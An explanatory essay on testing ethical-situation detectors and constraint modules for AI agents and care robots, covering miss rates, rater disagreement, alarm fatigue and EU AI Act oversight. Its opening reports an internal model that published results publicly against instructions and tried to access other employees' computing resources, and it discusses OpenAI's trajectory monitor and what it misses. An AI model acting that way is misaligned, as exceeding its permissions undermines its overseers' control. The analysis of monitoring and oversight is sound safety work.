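OpenAI had been using a new model internally that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it published them in a public GitHub repository instead because the benchmark's instructions called for that. OpenAI paused access to the model after several incidents and concluded that checking one action at a time wasn't enough, since each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

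The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI doesn't say how the monitor reaches its judgments, but it would be very hard to write a list of conditions for recognizing where a long and varied series of actions is heading.

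OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by rerunning a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It did not publish how many sessions it reran, what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards missed, or how often they interrupted harmless work. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

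In one of the missed cases described as "low severity", the model explored computing resources that it had no good reason to use, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. Many people would take this more seriously if a colleague did it. The test also used sessions with known problems, so it provides little evidence about problems that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but this record wouldn't include a problem that both the monitor and the staff overlooked.

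The monitor detects whether an agent is overstepping its limits, not whether a situation is ethically significant. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to send eviction notices to every tenant who is a day late with the rent, and one tenant has written that she is in hospital. The agent can send every notice without overstepping its limits. In the home-care example, a monitor of this kind would flag the robot if it gave the painkiller without approval, but probably not if it left the patient in agony.

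### Judgments in the labels

Learned detectors don't need a complete list of conditions, but they do need people to say which examples are bad. The detectors' criteria therefore come partly from those people's ethical judgments.

Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective and varies with the context and the person. They settled the labels for their images by a round of voting. Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each question and removed the cases with too little agreement. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because a score means little if there is no settled answer. But it also means that the 92.3 per cent applies to the clearer cases, while a robot in somebody's home would have to deal with the unclear ones too.

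A detector trained on majority labels can also be wrong for people who differ from the majority. Most raters might say that a widow shouldn't get a cheerful message about her anniversary, but a particular widow may have told the robot that she wants to keep celebrating it. The detector would still flag the message. Similarly, a detector trained on labels from people who see nothing wrong with bullfights wouldn't flag one.

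Designers who write a trigger also impose their views on other people, but anybody can read the trigger and object to it. Critics of a trained network have no written rules to examine. A constitution is a compromise, because people can read and amend its rules, but how the model applies a word like "harm" still depends on its training.

### Unfamiliar cases

A written list and a learned detector tend to fail differently in unfamiliar cases. A list with no condition for anniversaries will miss every anniversary message, and a careful reader could notice the gap beforehand. A language model might catch the message about the table for two but miss "It's the 14th! Time to order the flowers?" Nobody could predict this by reading the model, and testing it on one message might not reveal much about how it would handle the other.

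Learned detectors don't always do badly outside their training. Sermanet and colleagues generated their constitutions entirely from images, yet one of them raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people on written injury scenes from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent. That set had only 163 human labels, so the gain may amount to about eight cases, but it is evidence that rules from one kind of situation can help in another. The robot-arm governor, by contrast, did badly even on new texts from the dataset it was trained on. General-purpose models do better, probably because they have learned from far more varied material, but that variety also makes it hard to know which situations are new to them.

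### Errors shared by the agent and its detector

Language models make it particularly likely that a module will share the base controller's mistakes, because a designer may well use one for each.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and it was also higher for pairs of accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave better scores to models that resembled them. A designer who picked the two best models might therefore get less protection than their separate scores suggest. Neither paper measured how often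 two models miss the same ethically significant situations, which is what a designer would need to know.

How much a shared model matters depends on why the base controller made its mistake. If the home-care robot's base controller wrote the anniversary message because its language model doesn't connect anniversaries with grief, a module that uses the same model will probably let the message through. But suppose the model would have made the connection if asked, and the controller went ahead because its task was to send reminders. A module that uses the same model may well catch the message then, because the module's only task is to look for harm. The agents in *SEAM* made the second kind of mistake, so even an identical model could be useful as a detector.

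For mistakes of the first sort, the module needs something the controller lacks. It could use a model from another developer, which would reduce the overlap but not remove it. It could also have information the controller doesn't, such as notes from the patient's family. Or the designers could keep some fixed triggers alongside the learned detector. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes a layered approach of this kind, in which models reason about safety in general and simpler systems handle physical dangers such as collisions. A pressure sensor in a chair can't detect grief, but it won't make a language model's mistakes. If the patient has fallen and the model has misread the scene, the sensor can still register that she is no longer in her seat.

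## How the reliability of a detector can be measured

A care home choosing between fixed triggers, a language model or a mixture of the two would want to know how often each one goes wrong. There are two rates to measure:

- miss rate = misses ÷ all ethically significant situations
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all other situations

Both rates hold only for a stated operating domain, since a detector that works well in a quiet bedroom may fail on a noisy ward. They also depend on the standard used to decide which situations count as significant. A detector is reliable if both rates are low enough for its job, in that domain and by that standard. If a manufacturer leaves out the domain or the standard, nobody can check its claim that the detector is reliable.

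### Whose judgment sets the standard

We can test a smoke alarm by lighting a fire because everybody agrees on what a fire is, but no instrument shows whether a robot should have waited because a patient was embarrassed. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that anyone who builds a moral benchmark tacitly assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Philosophers dispute that assumption, and the paper concludes that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if there were no moral facts.

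That conclusion seems too strong for a care home's purposes. The home can ask whether the module flags what its nurses, patients and their families think it should, and this question has an answer whether or not there are moral facts. But the answer only shows how far the module agrees with those people. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers often measure sociological facts about what people accept and present them as facts about ethics. If a panel of nurses saw nothing wrong with discussing patients in front of those patients, a detector that ignored this habit would get a good score.

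The choice of panel also affects the result. The Andersons compared their program's answers with those of ethicists, a method that *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as an "ethical Turing test". Patients might have answered differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, notes that researchers have no shared dataset of moral norms, so they build a new one for each benchmark, which makes scores hard to compare across benchmarks.

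The answers also depend on what the testers ask. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a dress code and a building's rules about dogs. Each code prohibited three features. Some participants said whether an item had each feature, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Others saw the code and judged whether the item violated it. For each code, the researchers collected 20 labels of each kind for each of 2,000 items.

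People who judged violations directly found fewer of them than the other group did. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 points for school meals and dogs. Telling the other group about the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap. Under all four codes, models trained on that group's labels flagged more violations than human judges did.

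Many constraint modules work like the first procedure: an evidence layer reports features, and a rule layer draws the conclusion. Such a module could match people's factual answers perfectly and still raise alarms that people judging the whole case would consider false. The invented codes were much simpler than life in a sickroom, where the gap between factual answers and judgments of the whole case might be larger or smaller. Even so, testers should ask raters directly whether the robot ought to have acted differently, rather than infer the answer from a checklist.

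### How far raters agree

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading when most situations are harmless. Suppose two nurses watch 100 recordings and each flags 10. Five of these are the same recordings, so the nurses agree about 90 of the 100. But if each had flagged 10 at random, they would still have agreed about 82 on average. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

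A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters.

Even experts can score badly on these measures. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and rubric, but their intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. On one factor, their agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). They disagreed most about replies concerning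 suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach, but one emphasised safety, another engagement and the third culture, a kind of disagreement that hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't remove.

However, the psychiatrists were judging how good a reply was. They might all have agreed that a message about suicide needs attention, which is all a detector has to establish. The study is therefore stronger evidence of disagreement about what a module should do than about what it should detect.

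*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. Its raters generally agreed about how harmful models' outputs were, and there were almost no extreme differences. Most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", which is unfortunately where a detector meant to miss very little has to set its threshold.

Language models would be cheaper raters, but they disagree too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to between 10 and 20 per cent of a set of safety examples. Kilov and colleagues argue that we can trust a model to mark another model's moral sensitivity only if we already know that the marker is morally sensitive. They also warn that AI may now produce many of the answers in online surveys meant for people, so testers should probably recruit their raters in person.

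### Cases on which people disagree

The easiest way to deal with disputed cases is to drop them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks. Developers disclosed uncertainty about the labels in 94 per cent of these benchmarks, and they often excluded borderline cases.

Leaving borderline cases out of a test can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of clear cases and 30 per cent of borderline ones, and a fifth of the significant situations are borderline. Its measured miss rate would be 1 per cent if the test left out the borderline cases and 6.8 per cent if it included them.

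Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers and found two attitudes to disagreement among raters. Some developers saw it as an obstacle, and one of them had put expert raters through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their answers closer together. Others thought it reflected real differences in what people consider safe. Both views can be right about different cases. Discussion should help if one nurse has misheard the recording, but it may only hide their disagreement if the nurses value privacy differently.

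Testers can partly distinguish raters who have different standards from raters who are unsure. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) separates disagreement between raters from a rater's reliability, meaning the consistency of that person's own answers. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people's ethical judgments of the same treatments can reverse when the form of the question changes, so testers could check consistency by repeating some cases in a different form. If two nurses each answer consistently but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards, whereas a nurse who contradicts herself may just be unsure.

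When the disagreement is real, testers can keep everyone's labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes evaluations that compare a model's predicted distribution of labels with the distribution people actually gave. If 12 of 20 carers think that a robot should stop talking because the patient looks embarrassed, a score of 0.6 matches their views exactly. A test that used only the majority's answer would count 0.95 as a better score.

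A module that alerts a person still has to use the score to decide whether to do so. It seems reasonable to ask someone if a third of carers think something is wrong, but with a cut-off of one in twenty the robot might ask almost constantly. Testers could publish miss rates for several cut-offs, with separate figures for clear and disputed cases. On matters such as privacy, the patient's own answer should usually count for more than the panel's.

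### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are ethically significant. Its detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average, it catches 9.5 significant decisions and wrongly flags about 200 others, so fewer than 5 per cent of its flags are correct.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that the detector classifies correctly, would not reveal either problem. This detector is 98 per cent accurate, but a useless one that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

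The middle row below is the detector just described, and the other two show what a lower and a higher threshold might do:

| Threshold | Significant decisions caught | Other decisions flagged | Average misses | Average false alarms | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 0.1 | 999 | 1% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 200 | 5% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 41% |

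The detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent to catch 95 per cent of the significant decisions and have half of its flags be correct. It would have to get better at distinguishing significant decisions from others, because moving the threshold can't achieve both.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If the score is an accurate probability p that something significant is at stake, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, then flagging does less expected harm when:

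p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the module should flag any situation with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being ethically significant. Choosing that ratio is an ethical judgment, and it would be strange to choose the same one for a collapse and a mild embarrassment. Each false alarm can also do more harm as the number of alarms rises, because people may stop taking them seriously.

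Test results also overstate how often a detector's flags will be correct in use, where unacceptable cases are rarer. Nearly half of the cases in the robot-arm governor's main test were unacceptable, and about 73 per cent of its flags were correct. If its error rates stayed the same but only 10 decisions in 10,000 were unacceptable, about 0.3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

### How errors combine

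A rule can depend on several conditions, and a detector can misread any of them. The care-robot rule that sends for a nurse depends on four. If the robot reads each condition correctly 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all four correctly 0.97⁴ = 88.5 per cent of the time. With twenty conditions, the figure falls to 54 per cent.

Not every misreading changes what the robot does, and the errors may not be independent. If a dark room spoils all four readings at once, the robot could get all four right up to 97 per cent of the time. When a rule needs every reading to be right, it is better for the errors to occur together.

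If two detectors are meant to detect the same thing and each misses 5 per cent of significant situations, together they miss 0.25 per cent when their errors are independent, but up to 5 per cent when their errors coincide.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

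A constraint module could stop the robot whenever any of its detectors flags a decision, rather than taking a majority vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, so this approach might miss very little if ethical detection is at all similar. But if 15 detectors each wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless decisions independently, together they would flag 26 per cent.

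### What a test without failures shows

A detector that passes every test may still fail in use. Suppose it has a failure rate of p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the highest rate that such a result leaves open, with 95 per cent confidence, as the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

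If a detector has no failures in n trials, and n is more than about 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 750 trials, for example, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.4 per cent.

This holds for real use only if the trials are a random sample of real use. The 750 cases in the test by De Sanctis and colleagues had randomly generated conditions, so the bound applies to how the software handles such conditions, not to how it would perform over a day in a rehabilitation centre. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of reliability if the test could have overlooked them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who observe no side effects in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

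Even 750 real decisions would reveal little about how often the detector misses significant situations. If 1 decision in 1,000 is significant, there is a 47 per cent chance that none of the 750 will be. The n in the formula therefore has to be the number of significant situations. If the detector caught all of about 60 such situations, that would put its miss rate below 5 per cent, but at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 the robot would have to make about 60,000 decisions to meet that many.

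### Who supplied the facts

In 2018, Dennis and Fisher surveyed work including Arkin's governors, GenEth, ETHAN and the consequence engines. They found that the published case studies used very simple evidence or received it ready-made, and they called reasoning about evidence "particularly under-explored".

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) reported that researchers most often evaluated machine ethics systems by simulating dilemmas. The most popular was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill either five people or one. Of the ten systems he compared, three had user studies, three had only simulations and four had neither. Such dilemmas don't test detection, but Nallur thought engineers would keep using them until somebody proposed another objective test.

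Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 differ in where the facts came from:

| Evaluation | Source of the facts |
| --- | --- |
| De Sanctis and colleagues' care-robot rules | A program that stood in for the robot's perception |
| The robot-arm governor | Written descriptions |
| Jindal and colleagues' injury scenes | Written scenes and generated videos |
| *SEAM* | Screens that the agents opened as they worked |
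| OpenAI's monitor | Sessions in which a model had misbehaved |

The 2018 finding still largely holds for robots. The generated videos are an improvement because the model has to find the danger in moving pictures, but they don't come from a robot's own camera. Calinescu and colleagues recommend formally verifying that an agent satisfies its rules, which is useful but doesn't check whether the facts the agent relies on are accurate.

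Tests for software agents have changed more. A test screen can contain the same kind of information as a screen at work, so the agent has to find the important facts itself. Many realistic tests still don't measure what the agent does with those facts. *EEFA* (2026) points out that WebArena, in which agents do jobs such as managing email, measures whether they finish the task, but not how they treat private information they come across or whether they exceed their authority. Researchers could add such measurements without building a new environment.

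### A test that would measure detection

A better test would hide ethically significant situations in ordinary work. The home-care robot would spend several weeks in real homes, using its own cameras and microphones. The module would record its flags but not act on them, while a person stood by to prevent harm. Patients would have to agree to the trial and to the recordings, which would be intrusive.

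People who hadn't designed the module would then stage significant situations without announcing them. An actor might come to the door posing as a relative the patient has asked not to see. The family might tell the robot that a cardigan is a keepsake, and a tester could leave a copy of it on the chair on laundry day, so that a miss wouldn't ruin the original. The testers would calculate the miss rate from the staged cases and the false-alarm rate from the ordinary work around them.

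Staging is necessary because real misses are hard to find. In the base-rate example, about one in every 20,000 unflagged decisions is significant. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 unflagged decisions would almost certainly find no misses, even though the detector misses one significant decision in twenty.

Carers and patients would judge the recordings without knowing what the module had flagged. They would also need facts the robot didn't have, such as whose cardigan it was. If they saw only the robot's data, they would overlook the same things it did, and the test would count those misses as successes.

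When the module missed a case, the testers could run it again with the correct facts entered by hand. If the module then raised a flag, the fault was in the evidence layer. If it still missed the case, better sensors wouldn't help, and the designers would need to change the rules or the learned criterion.

Staged cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, as an actor's grimace may be easier to recognise than real pain, and testers might not think of unusual situations, such as a cat riding on a vacuum cleaner. They could get ideas from nurses, patients and records of past accidents, but the miss rate would still apply only to the kinds of situation they had staged. They would also need to weight each kind by how often it happens, because detecting a hundred staged falls could otherwise hide a complete failure to detect broken promises.

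The result would also go out of date. Li and colleagues argue that developers should integrate safety benchmarks with the settings where people use the systems, partly because those settings change. A module that passed its test while the patient's husband was alive would need new test cases after his death, even if the home's floor plan stayed the same.

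## Stopping the machine or alerting a person

How many errors a detector can make and still be useful depends on what the module does when the detector flags an action. Suppose it flags a home-care robot's plan to wash the cardigan on the bedroom chair. The module could block the wash. It could substitute another action, such as washing the towels, or delay the wash by leaving the cardigan until last, in case the patient wakes up and objects. It could gather information by searching its records for the cardigan's owner. Or it could alert a person by asking the patient or messaging her daughter.

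These responses do different amounts of harm when the flag is wrong. Let p be the probability that the patient treasures the item. Suppose that washing a treasured item does 100 units of harm, asking an unnecessary question does 1, and leaving ordinary laundry unwashed does 10. To keep things simple, count 1 for every question, necessary or not:

| What the robot does | Expected harm |
| --- | --- |
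| Washes the item | 100p |
| Asks the patient first | 1 |
| Leaves the item unwashed | 10(1 − p) |

If the patient is awake, asking her is best whenever p, the probability that the item is treasured, is between 1 and 90 per cent. If she is asleep and the laundry can't wait, the robot should leave the item unwashed whenever p is above about 9 per cent. Asking is therefore worthwhile even if 98 out of 99 questions are unnecessary, but leaving items unwashed is worthwhile only if the robot makes fewer than about ten mistakes for each treasured item it saves. The numbers are invented, and are based on the assumptions that the patient answers correctly and doesn't get more annoyed as the robot asks more questions.

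Gathering information can do harm too. Scheutz imagines a military vehicle carrying wounded people that receives a call for help from missing soldiers behind enemy lines. To find out how strong the enemy is before deciding whether to help, the vehicle would have to detour into enemy territory, which would endanger its passengers. A robot in a patient's home that switched on her bedroom camera to check on her would intrude on her privacy.

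### Forbidding one option after another

Blocking is the simplest response, but Scheutz warned that designers who keep patching a robot's rules may end up forbidding every option. Another of his examples shows how this could happen. A boy chases his ball in front of a self-driving car on a busy street, and the car can't brake in time to avoid him.

1. The car's rule is to continue along the street. This would probably kill the boy, so the designers add continuing to a set of forbidden actions.
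2. The car might now do nothing further, which for a moving car means at best braking and waiting. It would still hit the boy, so the designers forbid that as well.
3. The designers tell the car to choose the best action that is still permitted. It swerves into a parked car.
4. There is somebody in the parked car, whom the crash would probably kill. The designers forbid swerving, and now no permitted action is left.

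Let App be the set of actions available in the situation and Imp the set of forbidden ones. The third rule selects the action with the highest utility from App \ Imp, the available actions that aren't forbidden. In the fourth step that set is empty, so the rule selects nothing, and the car does what the second step forbade.

Scheutz considers one more repair, having the robot choose the action with the highest utility when every action is forbidden. He objects that the robot's utility function may not reflect how bad each violation is. If the car's function counted only repair costs and journey time, the car might choose to hit the boy rather than a parked car. Scheutz also mentions the view that some rights, such as the right to life, override utility. That view explains why killing the boy is forbidden, but it doesn't help the car choose when every option will probably kill someone.

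He concludes that the way robots make decisions must be reorganised much more fundamentally. A smaller change would be enough for some cases. When every plan violates something, ETHAN, the system for unmanned aircraft, can still pick the least bad one. But people have to rank the violations first, and they might rank killing the boy and killing the person in the parked car equally.

A module that can only veto actions can't avoid this difficulty. It needs a fallback for when it has vetoed every available action, and whoever chooses the fallback is making an ethical decision.

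### When stopping is safe

"If in doubt, stop" is a good rule for a machine whose actions are the main source of danger. A drone that holds fire can usually attack later, but it can't undo a strike on a funeral. The rule has exceptions even here, such as when soldiers under attack rely on the drone to defend them.

The rule is much worse for a machine that people depend on. When the home-care robot can't reach its supervisor and so withholds a painkiller, the patient stays in pain. If a robot stops halfway through lifting someone out of bed, it leaves them hanging in its arms. Stopping can also cause an accident, as when a car brakes sharply in fast traffic and the driver behind can't react in time.

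The harm from stopping also depends on how long the stop lasts. A robot that waits a minute before bringing a patient a glass of water does almost no harm, but one that waits all day may put the patient in hospital. Designers could give each stop a time limit, after which the module has to try something else.

Designers can also choose a better state for the machine to stop in. A car can pull over, and a lifting robot can lower the patient back onto the bed. But these are substitute actions, and the machine needs working sensors to carry them out. If the module intervened because the cameras had failed, pulling over might be as dangerous as continuing.

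### Leaving the ethics to people

One proposal is that a module should only alert a person, who would then decide what to do, and should never block or substitute anything itself. This would leave hard moral choices to humans, and a wrong flag would usually only waste some of their time.

Alerting a person works best when someone can respond before the harm happens. Nobody could respond in time to help the boy in the road. An alert can also be an inadequate response. Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded person and could either carry him to hospital or call for help and wait. If the robot takes energy use into account, it may call and wait because carrying him would use too much, even though he could die in the meantime.

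Even when there is plenty of time, somebody has to decide when the module should alert people and whom it should contact. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn asks how long a care system should wait when somebody hasn't moved for a while, and whether it should then inform the relatives or a medical service. She points out that these choices involve conflicts between values such as autonomy, privacy, health and the concerns of relatives.

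Suppose the system monitors an 82-year-old woman who lives alone. If it calls after 20 minutes without movement, it will interrupt her naps and report her long baths. If it waits 12 hours, she could spend a whole night on the floor with a broken hip. Data on her habits could show how unusual a two-hour pause is, but not how many interrupted naps are worth one earlier rescue. She might accept a greater risk to be left alone, while her son might want a call after half an hour.

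Who receives the alert matters just as much. If it goes to her son, he may learn that she was still in bed at noon and start arguing that she should move into a home. An ambulance crew may break down her door. A neighbour with a key would be quicker and cheaper, but she may not want the neighbour to see her undressed. The system could speak to her first, but she may be deaf or unconscious.

The module therefore can't leave every ethical choice to people by alerting them. But the woman could make these choices herself in advance, for instance by telling the system to ring the neighbour after two hours and her son only if the neighbour doesn't answer. Misselhorn suggests a care system that learns its user's values, and her later article *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses designing such systems as "moral avatars" of their users. She thinks this would suit only people who can still make basic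 decisions about their lives.

That condition could become a problem for people with dementia. The University of Stuttgart's *Machines with Morals* describes prototypes of home technology meant to help people in the early phase of the disease stay independent. Philosophers on the team designed a moral framework so that the technology would respect users' preferences. Someone might choose her alert settings in that phase and be unable to reconsider them two years later, when she is much more likely to fall or get lost.

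### What happens to alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors already leave the decision to people, and staff often hear so many alarms that they stop responding properly, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. On average, an alarm went off every 30 seconds in each of the two larger departments and every two minutes in the rural one.

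About 340,000 of these were technical alarms, which go off when the monitor can't read a vital sign, for example because an electrode has come loose. Only about 56,000 were for abnormal readings. A constraint module that alerted somebody whenever its evidence layer couldn't establish a fact might have the same problem.

The researchers couldn't tell how many alarms were false. Elsewhere, most alarms seem to need no response. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care research, reports estimates from earlier studies that 72 to 99 per cent of monitor alarms were clinically irrelevant or required no action. An alarm can be accurate and still require no action, as when a patient's heart rate is high but the staff already know why. One of the 20 staff whom Johansson and colleagues interviewed compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf".

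A common reply is that hospitals can sort alarms by urgency, and the Swedish data give this some support. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

This doesn't prove that sorting the alarms caused the faster response, because staff had to confirm a high-severity alarm at the bedside, whereas a low-severity one stopped by itself if the patient's readings returned to normal. Confirming an alarm also isn't the same as helping the patient, since a tired nurse might press the button and leave.

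A quarter of the lower-tier alarms also waited more than 14 minutes for an answer. That may be acceptable for a slightly fast pulse. But a care robot's designers would probably put falls in the urgent tier and matters such as privacy and embarrassment in the lower one, so the curtains might stay open for a quarter of an hour before anyone answered.

Hospitals can also try to reduce the number of alarms. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adjusting thresholds and properly preparing patients' skin for electrodes cut heart-related alarms by 9 to 50 per cent. Better skin contact shouldn't cause more misses, but a less sensitive threshold may, unless staff choose it to suit the patient.

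Fitting alarm thresholds to patients is harder to test than to recommend. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports on two intensive care units in an Israeli hospital that trained nurses to set the thresholds, previously the doctors' job. Observers recorded 435 alarm events before the change and 288 after. The share of monitor alarms that got any visible response, even a glance, rose from 65 to 69 per cent in the children's unit and stayed at 50 per cent in the adult unit.

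Most of the nurses felt more confident about setting thresholds, but this seems to have barely changed their behaviour. The study had no comparison group, and its main measure was how often staff responded, so it doesn't show that better thresholds fail to reduce the number of alarms. It does suggest that people who have learned to ignore alarms may not start responding again soon after the settings improve.

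People can also rely on a machine too much, which is called automation bias. Neither hospital study measured it, but some of the Swedish staff worried about colleagues who looked only at the numbers on the monitor. Some also said that deciding to remove a monitor was harder than deciding to attach one, because the monitor gave them a sense of security.

People may treat a lack of alerts from a constraint module as evidence that all is well. A daughter who gets a message whenever the robot is unsure about her mother's belongings might stop checking the bedroom herself. Reducing false alarms could increase this danger, because she would probably trust the module more when it sends no message. People would then be less likely to notice the situations it misses.

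### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with automation bias explicitly. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
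- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must also confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

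The words "in a safe state" matter for care robots and cars, because a button that only cut the power could make a robot drop a patient. But the article doesn't require a system to detect ethically significant situations or alert anyone to them, and it doesn't limit how many alerts a person may have to handle. A system with no constraint module could apparently comply if people could monitor, override and stop it.

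Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use the systems. Awareness alone may not achieve much. The Swedish staff were well aware of alarm fatigue but still described colleagues ignoring alarms.

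Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that a home monitor had a stop button and a warning about over-reliance. With an experiment, the inspector could measure how many staged emergencies the staff responded to, and how quickly. The monitor might pass the checklist even if staff ignored half its alarms, as they did in the adult unit in Israel.

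These duties don't apply yet. Many were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

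The same regulation moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which Article 14 doesn't apply directly, so a care robot sold as a machine rather than a medical device may get its oversight rules from machinery law. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A company that starts selling a high-risk medical monitor to private customers in July 2028 could therefore keep the same design and never have to meet Article 14.
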